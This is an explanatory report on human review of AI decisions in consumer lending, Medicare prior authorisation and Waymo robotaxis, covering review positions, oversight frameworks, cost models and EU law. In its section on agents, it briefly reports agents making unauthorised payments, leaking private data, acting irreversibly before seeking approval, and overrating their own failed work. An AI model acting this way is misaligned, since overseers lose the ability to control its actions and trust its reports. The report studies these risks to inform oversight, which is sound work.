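# Human oversight of AI decisions in consumer finance, health care and transport

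## The decisions AI agents make and where a person can review them

Human oversight of AI means that people watch what an AI system does and correct it when it goes wrong. It is now a practical concern in consumer finance, health care and transport, where software grants loans, screens requests for medical treatment and drives taxis with nobody at the wheel. Companies and lawmakers commonly promise that a "human in the loop" will guard against bad decisions. How well that person can do so depends on who they are, when they look, what they can see and what they can still change.

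A review point is a place in a workflow where a person can examine a decision and change it. It can be in one of four positions. In prior review, the usual meaning of "human in the loop", a person must approve each decision before it takes effect. In live monitoring, often called "human on the loop", a person watches the system at work and steps in when needed. In later review, a person examines decisions that have already taken effect, either in a sample or because somebody has appealed. In system-level review, people examine results across many decisions and then change the system, its limits or its use. An organisation whose staff cannot read everything may rely on an escalation trigger, a rule that sends a case from the AI to a person, for example above a certain sum of money or below a certain confidence score.

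### A loan application

Upstart, a US company whose lending marketplace serves more than 100 banks and credit unions, describes the steps of an automated loan in a company filing. The applicant submits a form, the platform verifies the information, and the company's technology then underwrites the risk, which means judging how likely the borrower is to repay. Upstart (2026) reports that it fully automates more than 90% of loans, with no intervention by its own staff. The figure appears to count loans made, which would leave out applicants who received no loan, and it does not cover intervention by the lenders' staff. KBRA, a credit rating agency, notes that partner lenders use the platform's model and verification process but apply their own underwriting standards. The lenders' employees therefore still exercise control, but by setting rules rather than reviewing individual applications.

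Other banks involve a person more closely in each case. Boston Consulting Group's *How Retail Banks Can Put Agentic AI to Work* (2026) recommends a workflow in which an AI system gathers the results of identity checks, sanctions screening, fraud signals and credit bureau data into a risk summary with a statement of confidence. Conventional models still assess credit risk and affordability. A member of staff reviews the evaluations before the bank approves or declines the application. This is prior review, but the underwriter starts from a summary and will miss whatever it leaves out unless they open the underlying records. Applicants can also act as reviewers, since often only they can tell that an income figure is wrong or that a debt belongs to someone with the same name, but they usually learn of the error only after a refusal.

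### A request for treatment

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Medicare, the US public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, long required it for only a short list of procedures. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* (Hanson, 2026) describes a pilot called WISeR, which in January 2026 extended the requirement to more than a dozen procedures in six states, with private technology companies as the reviewers. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), published by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, sets out the steps in the review.

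A doctor's office or hospital sends the request by web portal, fax or post. The company checks that the patient and the service fall under the pilot, and dismisses incomplete requests without considering medical need. For the rest, software and clinicians compare the medical documents with Medicare's coverage criteria, typically within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval holds for 120 days. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the agency aims for automatic approval "wherever possible" but requires a clinician with relevant expertise to review every refusal. This prior review therefore protects patients against wrongful refusals but leaves wrongful approvals for audits to find.

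After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like or ask for a peer-to-peer review, a conversation with a clinician who knows the specialty. To make a formal appeal, the doctor must first provide the treatment and submit the claim. Medicare then denies the claim, and the doctor can appeal that denial in the ordinary way. A patient who is afraid to go ahead without coverage never reaches that stage. Doctors can also skip the request, in which case the company reviews the claim against the same criteria after treatment and before payment. Any dispute is then about payment, because the patient has already had the procedure.

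CMS can look for problems across many cases, and it has already done so. Hanson reports on letters that the agency sent to four of the six contractors between January and March 2026. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters, and in Washington state the agency questioned patterns of denials. A clinician who reads one file at a time can't notice these problems, because finding them requires counting across cases.

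### A blocked road

The third decision, which takes seconds, is how a robotaxi should proceed when cones, a lorry or a police car block the street. Waymo, a US robotaxi company, reports in *Fleet response* (2024) that its driving software resolves the vast majority of such situations by itself. Otherwise, the software sends a question to a remote assistance worker, who sees live pictures from the exterior cameras and a three-dimensional model of what the car has detected, and can rewind the recordings. The question may be as narrow as which lane a row of cones closes off. The worker can answer it, tell the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software treats the reply as one more input and can reject it. If the car stops and cannot resume, roadside staff collect it.

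Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) adds that remote assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle, which fits a roster of about 70 on duty for 3,000 cars. The software triggers escalation, so people see only the situations it registers as doubtful. On 6 November 2026 a Waymo car came up behind a line of traffic that the California Highway Patrol had stopped to clear debris, and edged towards a gap near the patrol cars. Officers closed the gap, as Potter recounts in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, and so corrected the decision from outside the company's own review chain.

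Prior review can also fail when there are too many requests for staff to answer promptly. Waymo (2026) described the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 in a filing to California's utilities commission. Its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes they first request confirmation from a remote worker and wait for it. At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive faster than staff could answer them, and some cars stood still at junctions. The company suspended the service at about 5.55 pm. It logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, not all of them at dark lights. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo later made system-level changes, adding an alert for sudden surges in such requests and a way to mark a whole district as blacked out so that cars request confirmation less often. Regulators also act at the system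 level. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, reports that California banned the cars from its freeways in November 2026, and that Waymo then issued a recall, carried out as a software update, over closed freeway lanes and junctions under manual control.

The table sets out where review could sit in each workflow, and who would do it.

| Position | Loan application | Prior authorisation | Robotaxi at a blocked road |
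| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prior review | Bank underwriter reads the file before approval or refusal | Licensed clinician examines each refusal before it goes out | Remote worker confirms that the car may proceed |
| Live monitoring | Fraud staff watch payouts and can hold one | Contractor's managers watch the queue and its deadlines | Operations staff watch the fleet and can suspend service |
| Later review | Quality-control staff reread a sample; the customer complains | CMS audits decisions; patient or doctor appeals a denied claim | Safety staff study recordings after a collision or complaint |
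| System-level review | Risk managers and supervisors compare refusals and defaults | CMS compares denial patterns between contractors | Company and regulator change software, area or road types |

### Why approving the last step may come too late

Older tools in these sectors were mostly scoring models, which take in data about an applicant or a patient and return a number. The number has no effect until somebody acts on it. An AI agent plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, such as moving money or booking care.

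Suppose an agent handling a loan application reads a payslip, orders a credit report, writes to the employer, flags the file for suspected fraud and drafts a refusal. An underwriter who sees only the draft can stop the letter from going out, but the employer has already received the agent's message. If the agent misread the salary on the payslip, its summary now presents the wrong figure as fact. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue for similar reasons that checking outputs cannot reliably catch an agent's errors. Agents produce intermediate actions faster than anyone can properly review them, and an early mistake spreads through the later steps. Their examples of what can go wrong along the way include unauthorised payments and the release of private data.

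*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, points out that someone who approves an agent's plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command, while someone who sees every command may miss the one that matters among hundreds. If the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks for approval, the survey calls the exchange "notification rather than control".

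The usual proposal is to have people review only selected steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that people decide at defined points, chosen according to the risk, reversibility and sensitivity of the action, and that agents with a good record need fewer approvals. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests pausing only the steps that depend on the one in question, so that other work can continue. For example, while an underwriter looks at a doubtful payslip, the identity check can go on but the payout must wait. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollback may be impossible once an agent has taken an irreversible action, and that even workable oversight is costly and reduces the autonomy for which firms buy agents.

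Loosening approvals as the record improves can also leave reviewers out of practice. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a 1983 observation by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the worse prepared they are when it fails. Sending a reviewer only one case in a thousand may be a sensible use of their time, but they may be unprepared for that case when it arrives.

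### A framework for oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers the most developed vocabulary for arrangements of this kind. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. "Deliberate" means that an organisation must assign people to the job and train them for it. Several people or firms may share the work of monitoring the system and intervening when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a count of completed reviews is not enough to show that it works.

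The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer includes the job, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. In the paper's example, software marks suspected bleeding on head scans and a radiologist or emergency doctor makes the diagnosis. The oversight layer includes the people who supervise this work and their own tools, duties and time, such as a senior radiologist who audits decisions and a safety officer who looks for a slow decline in the software's accuracy. The layers describe roles rather than individuals, so a radiologist who overrides a false alarm and reports the pattern to a superior works in both.

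Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer again, into at least three:

- Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight works on accumulated results and leads to retraining, redesign or a change in how staff use the system.
- Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that the developer retrain a model.

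Prior review and live monitoring both belong to real-time oversight, and system-level review covers most of the other two. An appeal fits less well because it corrects a single decision, as real-time oversight does, but only after the harm has begun. In lending and insurance, an appeal is often the only review the affected person can start, so later review is worth keeping as a separate position.

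Oversight can have three aims, each more demanding than the last. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of what it can do, as roadside staff do with a stranded robotaxi. In error detection, a person must notice a wrong output even though the system has raised no alarm, as a clinician must when checking a proposed refusal. In synergy, a person corrects wrong outputs and leaves right ones alone reliably enough that human and machine together do better than either would alone. A firm that promises synergy but staffs only for handover is promising more than its staffing can support.

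The framework came out of discussions at a 2025 research seminar in Germany. Gaube and colleagues tried it out by filling in a template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave responsibility to the other. This finding is useful, but it comes from an exercise on paper, and nobody has yet measured whether organisations that adopt the template prevent more harm. Gaube and colleagues also doubt that real-time oversight is feasible where several agents interact.

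### What makes a reviewer more than a signature

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Mitchell and colleagues describe two related problems. People who see the machine's answer before forming their own tend to agree with it, and users who face one approval prompt after another stop reading what they approve. These problems can affect diligent reviewers too, because someone who has seen 200 correct summaries in a row has some reason to expect the next to be correct.

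Oversight is meaningful when the people doing it have the ability, authority, time and incentive to change the outcome. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises similar conditions from work by Sterz and others, in which an effective overseer has the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see the risk, command of their own faculties (a tired person may lack it) and the will to do the job properly.

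Time is the easiest condition for organisations to take away. Faas and colleagues gave four groups of three people, from psychology and computer science, 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on two exercises with 41 student answers each, or under 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on areas where the AI was weak or on answers that were borderline between marks. The groups were small and the task was an exercise, but this preference is consistent with the case for escalation triggers.

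Incentives are harder to judge from outside. In the Medicare pilot, CMS pays the reviewing companies a percentage of the savings from their reviews, which gives them a reason to refuse coverage. To counter this, the agency audits the companies, pays them less for inaccurate decisions, and withholds the payment when a claimant wins on appeal. The last measure works only if people appeal. The clinician who examines each refusal may have all the necessary qualifications and authority and still work for a firm that earns more when the refusal stands.

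### Who receives reports

Information about these systems reaches five audiences in very different forms. Reviewers see one case at a time, as a risk summary, a medical file or a camera feed. Managers see aggregate figures, including the override rate, which is the share of reviewed AI decisions that reviewers change. A low override rate can mean either that the system is accurate or that reviewers are inattentive.

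Regulators receive what companies must disclose by law or in answer to a direct question. Waymo first claimed that its count of stopped cars was confidential, then gave it in answer to a judge's questions. The public often gets information late and by accident. The CMS letters on the Medicare pilot came out in October 2026, about seven months after the last one, because a digital-rights group had sued for them.

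People affected by the decisions receive at most a notice. In the Medicare pilot, the letter goes to the doctor or supplier, with a copy to the patient. If coverage is denied, CMS requires the letter to include a detailed explanation and instructions for resubmission and peer-to-peer review. Hanson reports that some letters sent in Washington state were blank or incomplete. Someone who receives a blank letter still has the right to challenge the decision but has no explanation to respond to.

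### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Cost models calculate when a review step pays for itself, but their results are only as good as the figures used, above all the share of errors that reviewers catch. Legal and supervisory documents establish what organisations must do, but not what happens in practice. For example, a rule that a clinician must review every refusal doesn't show whether the clinician spends ten minutes or ten seconds on each one.

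Experiments come closest to showing how wrong advice from an AI system affects professionals' judgement. Researchers can isolate this effect by giving some participants wrong advice and others right advice. But the conditions are artificial, because sessions are short, participants know that someone is observing them, and errors are usually far more common than they would be at work.

Fierce Healthcare's *Docs remain skeptical of insurers' pledge to ease prior auth* reports that in a December 2025 poll of 1,000 US physicians, 24% said that qualified clinicians consistently carry out prior authorisation reviews. In *Latest prior auth survey shows promised reform remains elusive*, the American Medical Association (AMA), which ran the poll, treats the result as evidence that insurers have broken a promise. It may be, but the poll records physicians' experience and opinions, physicians see only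 part of what happens inside an insurer, and the AMA campaigns on the issue.

Operating records cover what happened, often for every case. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports significant declines in use of the services that the WISeR pilot covers. Use would decline if the pilot stopped useless procedures, but also if it kept patients from care they needed. Distinguishing between these explanations requires data on the patients' health.

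Case reports show how a failure came about and prove that it can happen. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Such reports cannot be used to estimate how often failures occur, and journalists hear of the dramatic ones first. Studies of reporting and appeals show what people learned about a decision and how often a review reversed it. But people who appeal are a selected group, probably with stronger cases or more help than the rest, so their success rate cannot simply be applied to everyone who accepted the first decision.

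## Calculating when a review step is worth its cost

A reviewer who checks an AI system's decisions corrects some wrong ones, overturns some right ones and spends time on all of them. Review is worthwhile only if the errors it prevents would have cost more than the errors it introduces and the reviewer's time combined.

### The review condition

Let p be the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, and L the harm that a wrong decision does if nobody corrects it. Without review, the average harm is p·L per decision. A reviewer who catches a share d of the errors reduces this to p·(1−d)·L. But the reviewer also overturns a share f of the correct decisions, which make up 1−p of the total, and each of these mistakes does harm M. Every review also costs c in staff time and delay. Review lowers the total when

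p·d·L > (1−p)·f·M + c

The left side is the harm that review prevents. The right side is the harm and expense that it adds.

As an illustration, suppose a lender's AI approves loans, and 2% of its approvals are mistakes that lose $5,000 each. A reviewer catches 60% of the mistakes, wrongly refuses 3% of the good loans at a loss of $1,000 each, and costs $8 a case. The benefit is 0.02 × 0.60 × $5,000 = $60 per loan, and the cost is 0.98 × 0.03 × $1,000 + $8 = $37.40, so review pays. If the reviewer catches only 30% of the mistakes, the benefit falls to $30 and review no longer pays. The break-even catch rate is about 37%.

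| Illustrative lender | Reviewer catches 60% | Reviewer catches 30% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bad approvals stopped, per 1,000 loans | 12 | 6 |
| Bad approvals missed, per 1,000 loans | 8 | 14 |
| Good loans wrongly refused, per 1,000 loans | 29 | 29 |
| Override rate | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Benefit per loan | $60 | $30 |
| Cost per loan | $37.40 | $37.40 |
| Net result per loan | +$22.60 | −$7.40 |

Even the better reviewer introduces more errors than they correct, raising wrong decisions from 20 per 1,000 to about 37. Review is worth its cost only because a bad loan costs five times as much as a lost good one. The override rate is nearly the same in both columns, so a manager who watches only that rate could miss the point at which review starts losing money.

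To estimate d and f, an organisation must record the outcome of each case. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical proposal for software that reads financial documents, recommends counting four outcomes separately: errors that reviewers correct, errors they accept, correct outputs they change needlessly, and unclear cases they pass on to someone else. Accepted errors are the hardest to count because nobody noticed them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, suggests planting known errors among the cases and counting how many of them reviewers find.

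Some cost models ignore reviewers' mistakes. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always right, to isolate the effect of where an organisation sets its threshold for review. For the lender above, that assumption would raise the net gain from $22.60 to $92 a loan. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of checks on US food benefits, varies the reviewers' success rate. When people reviewed only cases that the AI had flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if reviewers corrected 60% of the real errors in those cases, and 21 did if reviewers corrected all of them. Raising the AI's detection rate from 60% to 100% had the same effect in the simulation.

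The condition also needs separate figures for each kind of mistake. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, studied forecasts of when a river becomes too warm for salmon. They set the cost of a missed warm day at 100, a false alarm at 3 and a review at 1. With a perfect reviewer, a forecast of "safe" is worth reviewing if it has more than a 1% chance of being wrong, but a forecast of "too warm" is worth reviewing only if that chance is above 33%. A lender would likewise need separate figures for wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals. It would also have to decide whose losses to count, because a wrongful refusal may lose the lender a little interest but prevent the applicant from buying a house.

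### How long a reviewer should look

The catch rate depends partly on how much time the organisation pays for. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows a formula from search theory in which the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. If κ is five minutes, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes and 86% in ten. By this formula, a reviewer whose catch rate has fallen from 60% to 30% is spending about 60% less time on each case. If the lender's $8 is all staff time, that cut saves about $5 a loan but gives up $30 of benefit, enough to turn the gain into a loss.

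Lijo also works out when checking should stop altogether. In his example, an error takes ten minutes to fix if someone catches it and ten hours to unwind if no one does, so checking is worthwhile only while more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. While the AI's error rate is above that level, a well-informed worker lets errors through at the same 0.85% however accurate the AI is, because they check less as it improves. A better AI saves time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through. The exact result depends on the search formula and changes under other assumptions.

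A reviewer's beliefs about the AI's error rate also matter. In Lijo's model, a worker who thinks the AI errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes a task, but loses 33.5 minutes once the time spent dealing with the extra errors is counted. He tested this with an AI system as the reviewer, checking short briefs against company filings. When he told it the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. The experiment did not test people, but it shows how a reassuring accuracy figure could lower d.

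An organisation that wants to drop review must first show that the error rate, p, is below the break-even rate. As a rule of thumb, showing this with 95% confidence requires auditing about three divided by the break-even rate in cases and finding no errors. In Lijo's example, that means 352 cases. The lender with the better reviewer has a break-even rate of about 1.25%, so it would need about 240.

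### Sending only some cases to people

An organisation can apply the condition to individual cases instead of the average one. If a loan file has a 10% chance of being wrong, the lender's review brings a benefit of $300 and costs $35. If the chance is 0.5%, the benefit is $15 and the cost is about $38. This is the argument for selective review, in which staff see only the cases where their attention is worth most.

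Yu and colleagues show that when reviewers are scarce, the best policy is to review cases in order of expected saving, so each review is expected to save less than the one before. Ranking by uncertainty alone can give a different order. For example, a $50,000 loan with a 1% chance of total loss has an expected loss of $500, while a $2,000 loan with a 10% chance has an expected loss of only $200, even though the AI is less certain about the smaller loan.

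The idea goes back to a rule that C. K. Chow published in 1970, under which a classifier declines to decide when its confidence is too low. In 2018 Madras and others objected that the rule does not account for how good the human is. They proposed "learning to defer", which trains the system to hand a case to a person when the person is more likely to get it right. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), who recount this history in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, added unequal error costs and limits on each reviewer's workload. On financial fraud alerts their method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%. However, the nine fraud analysts were simulated, and most of the researchers worked for Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software.

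In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) compared an algorithm with real doctors' judgements on whether patients with diabetes needed a specialist, based on photographs of the back of the eye. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%, measured against a diagnosis that several doctors had agreed on after discussion. Raghu and colleagues then trained two more models to predict, for each image, how likely the algorithm and the doctors were to be wrong. They gave the algorithm the images where it had the greatest advantage and used the doctors' freed time on the rest, so that more than one doctor could look at a hard image. This reduced the error rate to about 3.5%, compared with about 4% if the algorithm had decided every case.

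The researchers could also pick out 44% of the images on which the algorithm made no errors, or 35% using only the algorithm's uncertainty. Doctors were less likely than the algorithm to err on just 5% of images, so much of the value of triage may lie in giving hard cases a second or third opinion. But the researchers reused existing diagnoses, so they did not observe doctors who knew that an algorithm was handling the easy cases.

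Elaborate methods of choosing cases for review do not always lower the total cost. In the river study, a model that combined six signals was slightly better at ranking likely errors than the classifier's confidence score. Yet the confidence rule led to a lower total cost, 0.416 per day against 0.567, where 1 is the cost of a single review. Small mistakes in the estimated risk matter when a 1% threshold decides who looks at a case.

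Later review may aim to estimate how often the AI is wrong in each product or region, which calls for a different way of selecting cases. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, recommend more human checks where accuracy matters more, where the AI's answers leave more variation unexplained, and where a check costs less. In a real survey of 68 questions, their method needed at most 4.5% fewer human answers than an equal split to reach the same precision, so a plain random sample would have done nearly as well there.

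### When the AI is confidently wrong

Selective review fails if the AI gives its wrong answers high scores. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents from three companies on 100 programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The estimates averaged 73%, 77% and 61%, while the true success rates were 35%, 22% and 27%.

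The agents were overconfident, and they also struggled to tell good work from bad. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.51 and 0.58. An organisation could easily correct uniform overconfidence by raising the threshold, but no threshold helps much if right and wrong answers receive the same scores. Telling the agents to look for bugs reduced the share of failed solutions that they rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%, but a 70% threshold would still let many failures through. The models date from late 2025 and the tasks were hard, so a bank would have to test its current system rather than rely on these figures.

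One safeguard is to review some cases that the AI has not flagged. In the food-benefit simulation, when the AI caught only 60% of the errors it could detect, reviewing only flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to the target, while combining this with ordinary review brought 25 to the target.

### When the reviewer shares the AI's mistake

In the condition, d is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer catches, which may be much lower than the reviewer's general accuracy. An underwriter who takes an applicant's income from the AI's summary can't notice that the AI misread the payslip. If half of the errors made by the lender's AI are of this kind, and the reviewer catches 60% of the others, d is 30% and review is no longer worth its cost.

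People and AI can also find the same cases difficult even when they don't share a document. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites evidence that the breast lesions radiologists struggle with on mammograms are hard for AI too, and proposes an audit that compares human and AI errors on the same cases. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) compared human and language-model predictions in forecasting and social science, and found that the two sets of errors tended to go in the same direction. They prove that someone who is unsure how good an AI is will still be guaranteed to benefit from its advice if its errors tend to go in the opposite direction to their own. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, that guarantee requires a better AI or a worse human.

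A second AI may be an even less independent check. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) used questions about AI safety and found a correlation of 0.41 between human and model errors, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models from different companies. Groups of three people were slightly less accurate than the AI overall, but on 12.7% of all the questions they were right and one of the models was wrong. An organisation could use all of those correct answers only if it always knew whom to believe, which no real organisation does.

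When the reviewer and the AI make the same error, their agreement is also easy to mistake for confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who counts the same evidence twice by treating agreement with the AI as independent support, even though both rely on overlapping information. Giving the reviewer evidence the AI did not use, such as the original payslip or a call to the employer, addresses this. In related work, *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) finds that limits managers place on an algorithm's prices usually add nothing if the algorithm is sound and has plenty of data. They can help when the algorithm lacks knowledge of the market, rests on a wrong model or has learned from corrupted data.

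### Queues

The cost of review includes the time a case spends waiting. Suppose one reviewer can handle 60 cases an hour. If 50 arrive each hour, a case spends an average of five minutes waiting and one minute in review. If 58 arrive, the average wait rises to 29 minutes.

These figures come from the simplest standard queue model, in which the average time is one hour divided by the difference between the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour and the number that arrive per hour. The model assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that review times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one minute, that the reviewer takes cases in order, and that the system has run long enough to settle. At 60 or more arrivals an hour it never settles, and the queue keeps growing. Waymo's remote staff faced something similar during the San Francisco power cut.

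Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a more general formula that allows for different patterns of review time. If every review took exactly one minute, the waiting times would halve, to 2.5 and 14.5 minutes. Occasional very long cases would lengthen them. Such cases matter in AI-assisted work because most drafts need only a quick look, but a few errors escape and return later as complaints or repairs. In one of their examples, AI reduces the average human time per task from 60 to 51 minutes, yet tasks wait longer than under manual handling unless the team is already busy.

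Congestion also changes how people review. Bartolucci and Vivo show that a reviewer who weighs the harm of a missed error against the delay to everyone else in the queue will check fewer cases as the queue lengthens. In their example, when risky drafts become more common, the minimum risk at which a draft gets any review rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer is acting sensibly given the workload, not out of laziness or bias, but scrutiny falls just when more of the drafts are wrong.

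A small change to an escalation trigger can therefore greatly reduce the average time. Cutting referrals by 14%, from 58 an hour to 50, shortens it by 80%. If a manager sets a trigger purely by the risk of each case, without counting how many cases it will send, reviewers may see the right files too late.

### Time to harm and reversibility

Prior review is possible only if a person can decide before the chance to prevent harm has passed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* requires that the time available exceed the time a competent reviewer needs. When there is too little time, people should set limits in advance and let the system act within them. Time spent in the queue also counts, so a reviewer who needs one minute but has a 29-minute queue cannot prevent a harm that is ten minutes away.

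Many driving decisions must be made too quickly for a person to review them first. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, and if a child runs into the road, the car must brake before a remote worker could make sense of the camera image. People can still decide beforehand where and how fast the car may drive, and study its behaviour afterwards. But a robotaxi that has stopped in front of traffic cones can wait for an answer. The main drawback of waiting is that it blocks the street, which can be serious if an ambulance is behind the robotaxi.

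The more harm an organisation can undo, the less it loses by reviewing decisions after they take effect. Let u be the share of the harm that it can still undo when later review finds the error. With the same reviewer, prior review prevents p·d·L of harm per decision, and later review undoes p·d·u·L. Prior review is therefore worth an extra p·d·(1−u)·L per decision, which the organisation must weigh against the cost of delaying every decision. For the lender with the 60% catch rate, the extra value is $6 a case if 90% of the harm is reversible and $60 if none is.

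Irreversible payments are a strong case for prior review. Once a fraudster has received a transfer and moved the money on, a later reviewer may find the error but recover nothing, while wrongly holding an honest payment for ten minutes usually does little harm. A credit limit that is slightly too low is better suited to later review, since the bank can raise it and the customer has lost little in the meantime.

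Reversing a decision does not always undo its harm. An insurer can withdraw a refusal of treatment, but the patient may already have gone untreated for weeks. The estimate of u has to reflect what happens to the person before the error is corrected. Because u also falls with time, a daily check may save money that would be gone by the time of a monthly audit.

### Does a person improve on the AI alone?

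*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with AI had average scores 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations lower than the better of the human or the AI alone. Many people who argue for human review assume that a person and an AI together will do better than the AI alone.

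The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one set of experiments on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. With pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This is a problem for human review, because firms are most likely to automate tasks at which the AI is already better.

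Later evidence is mixed. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the meta-analysis found no overall gain or loss when restricted to studies from 2022 and 2023. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone updated their meta-analysis in *AutoAnalysis*, this time covering only generative AI. They drew on 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results also measured the AI alone, and in those the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Results varied widely between experiments. Some of the figures may also be wrong, because AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage.

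Neither analysis is enough to determine whether a particular review step is worthwhile. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, which is closer to checking every case than to selective review. The pooled scores also aren't weighted by the harm that errors would do in a bank or hospital. For example, the reviewer in the lender illustration lowers accuracy from 98% to about 96% but still saves money. The analyses do show that a firm cannot assume that adding a person will help and must measure d and f for its own staff.

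There is also some evidence for dividing the work between people and AI. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a reliable gain. In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour had better results when measured against whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. The researchers call this finding exploratory because those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways.

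## What laws and supervisors require of human review

Most legal rules fix in advance when a person must review a decision, however accurate the AI is, and few depend on whether the review is worth its cost. Lawmakers write them this way to protect interests that a firm's own calculation may leave out, such as a patient's interest in having a doctor judge their case. The rules differ in the stage at which they require review and in how they distinguish a real review from a mere signature.

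### When a decision counts as automated

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A firm may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the outcome.

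A firm can therefore comply in two ways. It can involve a person before the decision, so that the decision is no longer solely automated, or it can automate the decision and offer later review to anyone who asks. The first option frees the firm from Article 22's safeguards for solely automated decisions, which gives firms a reason to add a reviewer who does very little. The protection people receive therefore depends heavily on how strictly authorities and courts judge the reviewer's role. Under guidelines that European data protection authorities revised in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

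The EU's Court of Justice ruled on a related way around the rule in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for a woman whose bank then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the bank made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would escape Article 22 because it made no decision, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. Calculating a score can therefore still count as an automated decision when a bank employee signs the refusal, if the employee nearly always follows the score. The Court of Justice did not say how often a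 lender must depart from a score before it stops drawing strongly on it.

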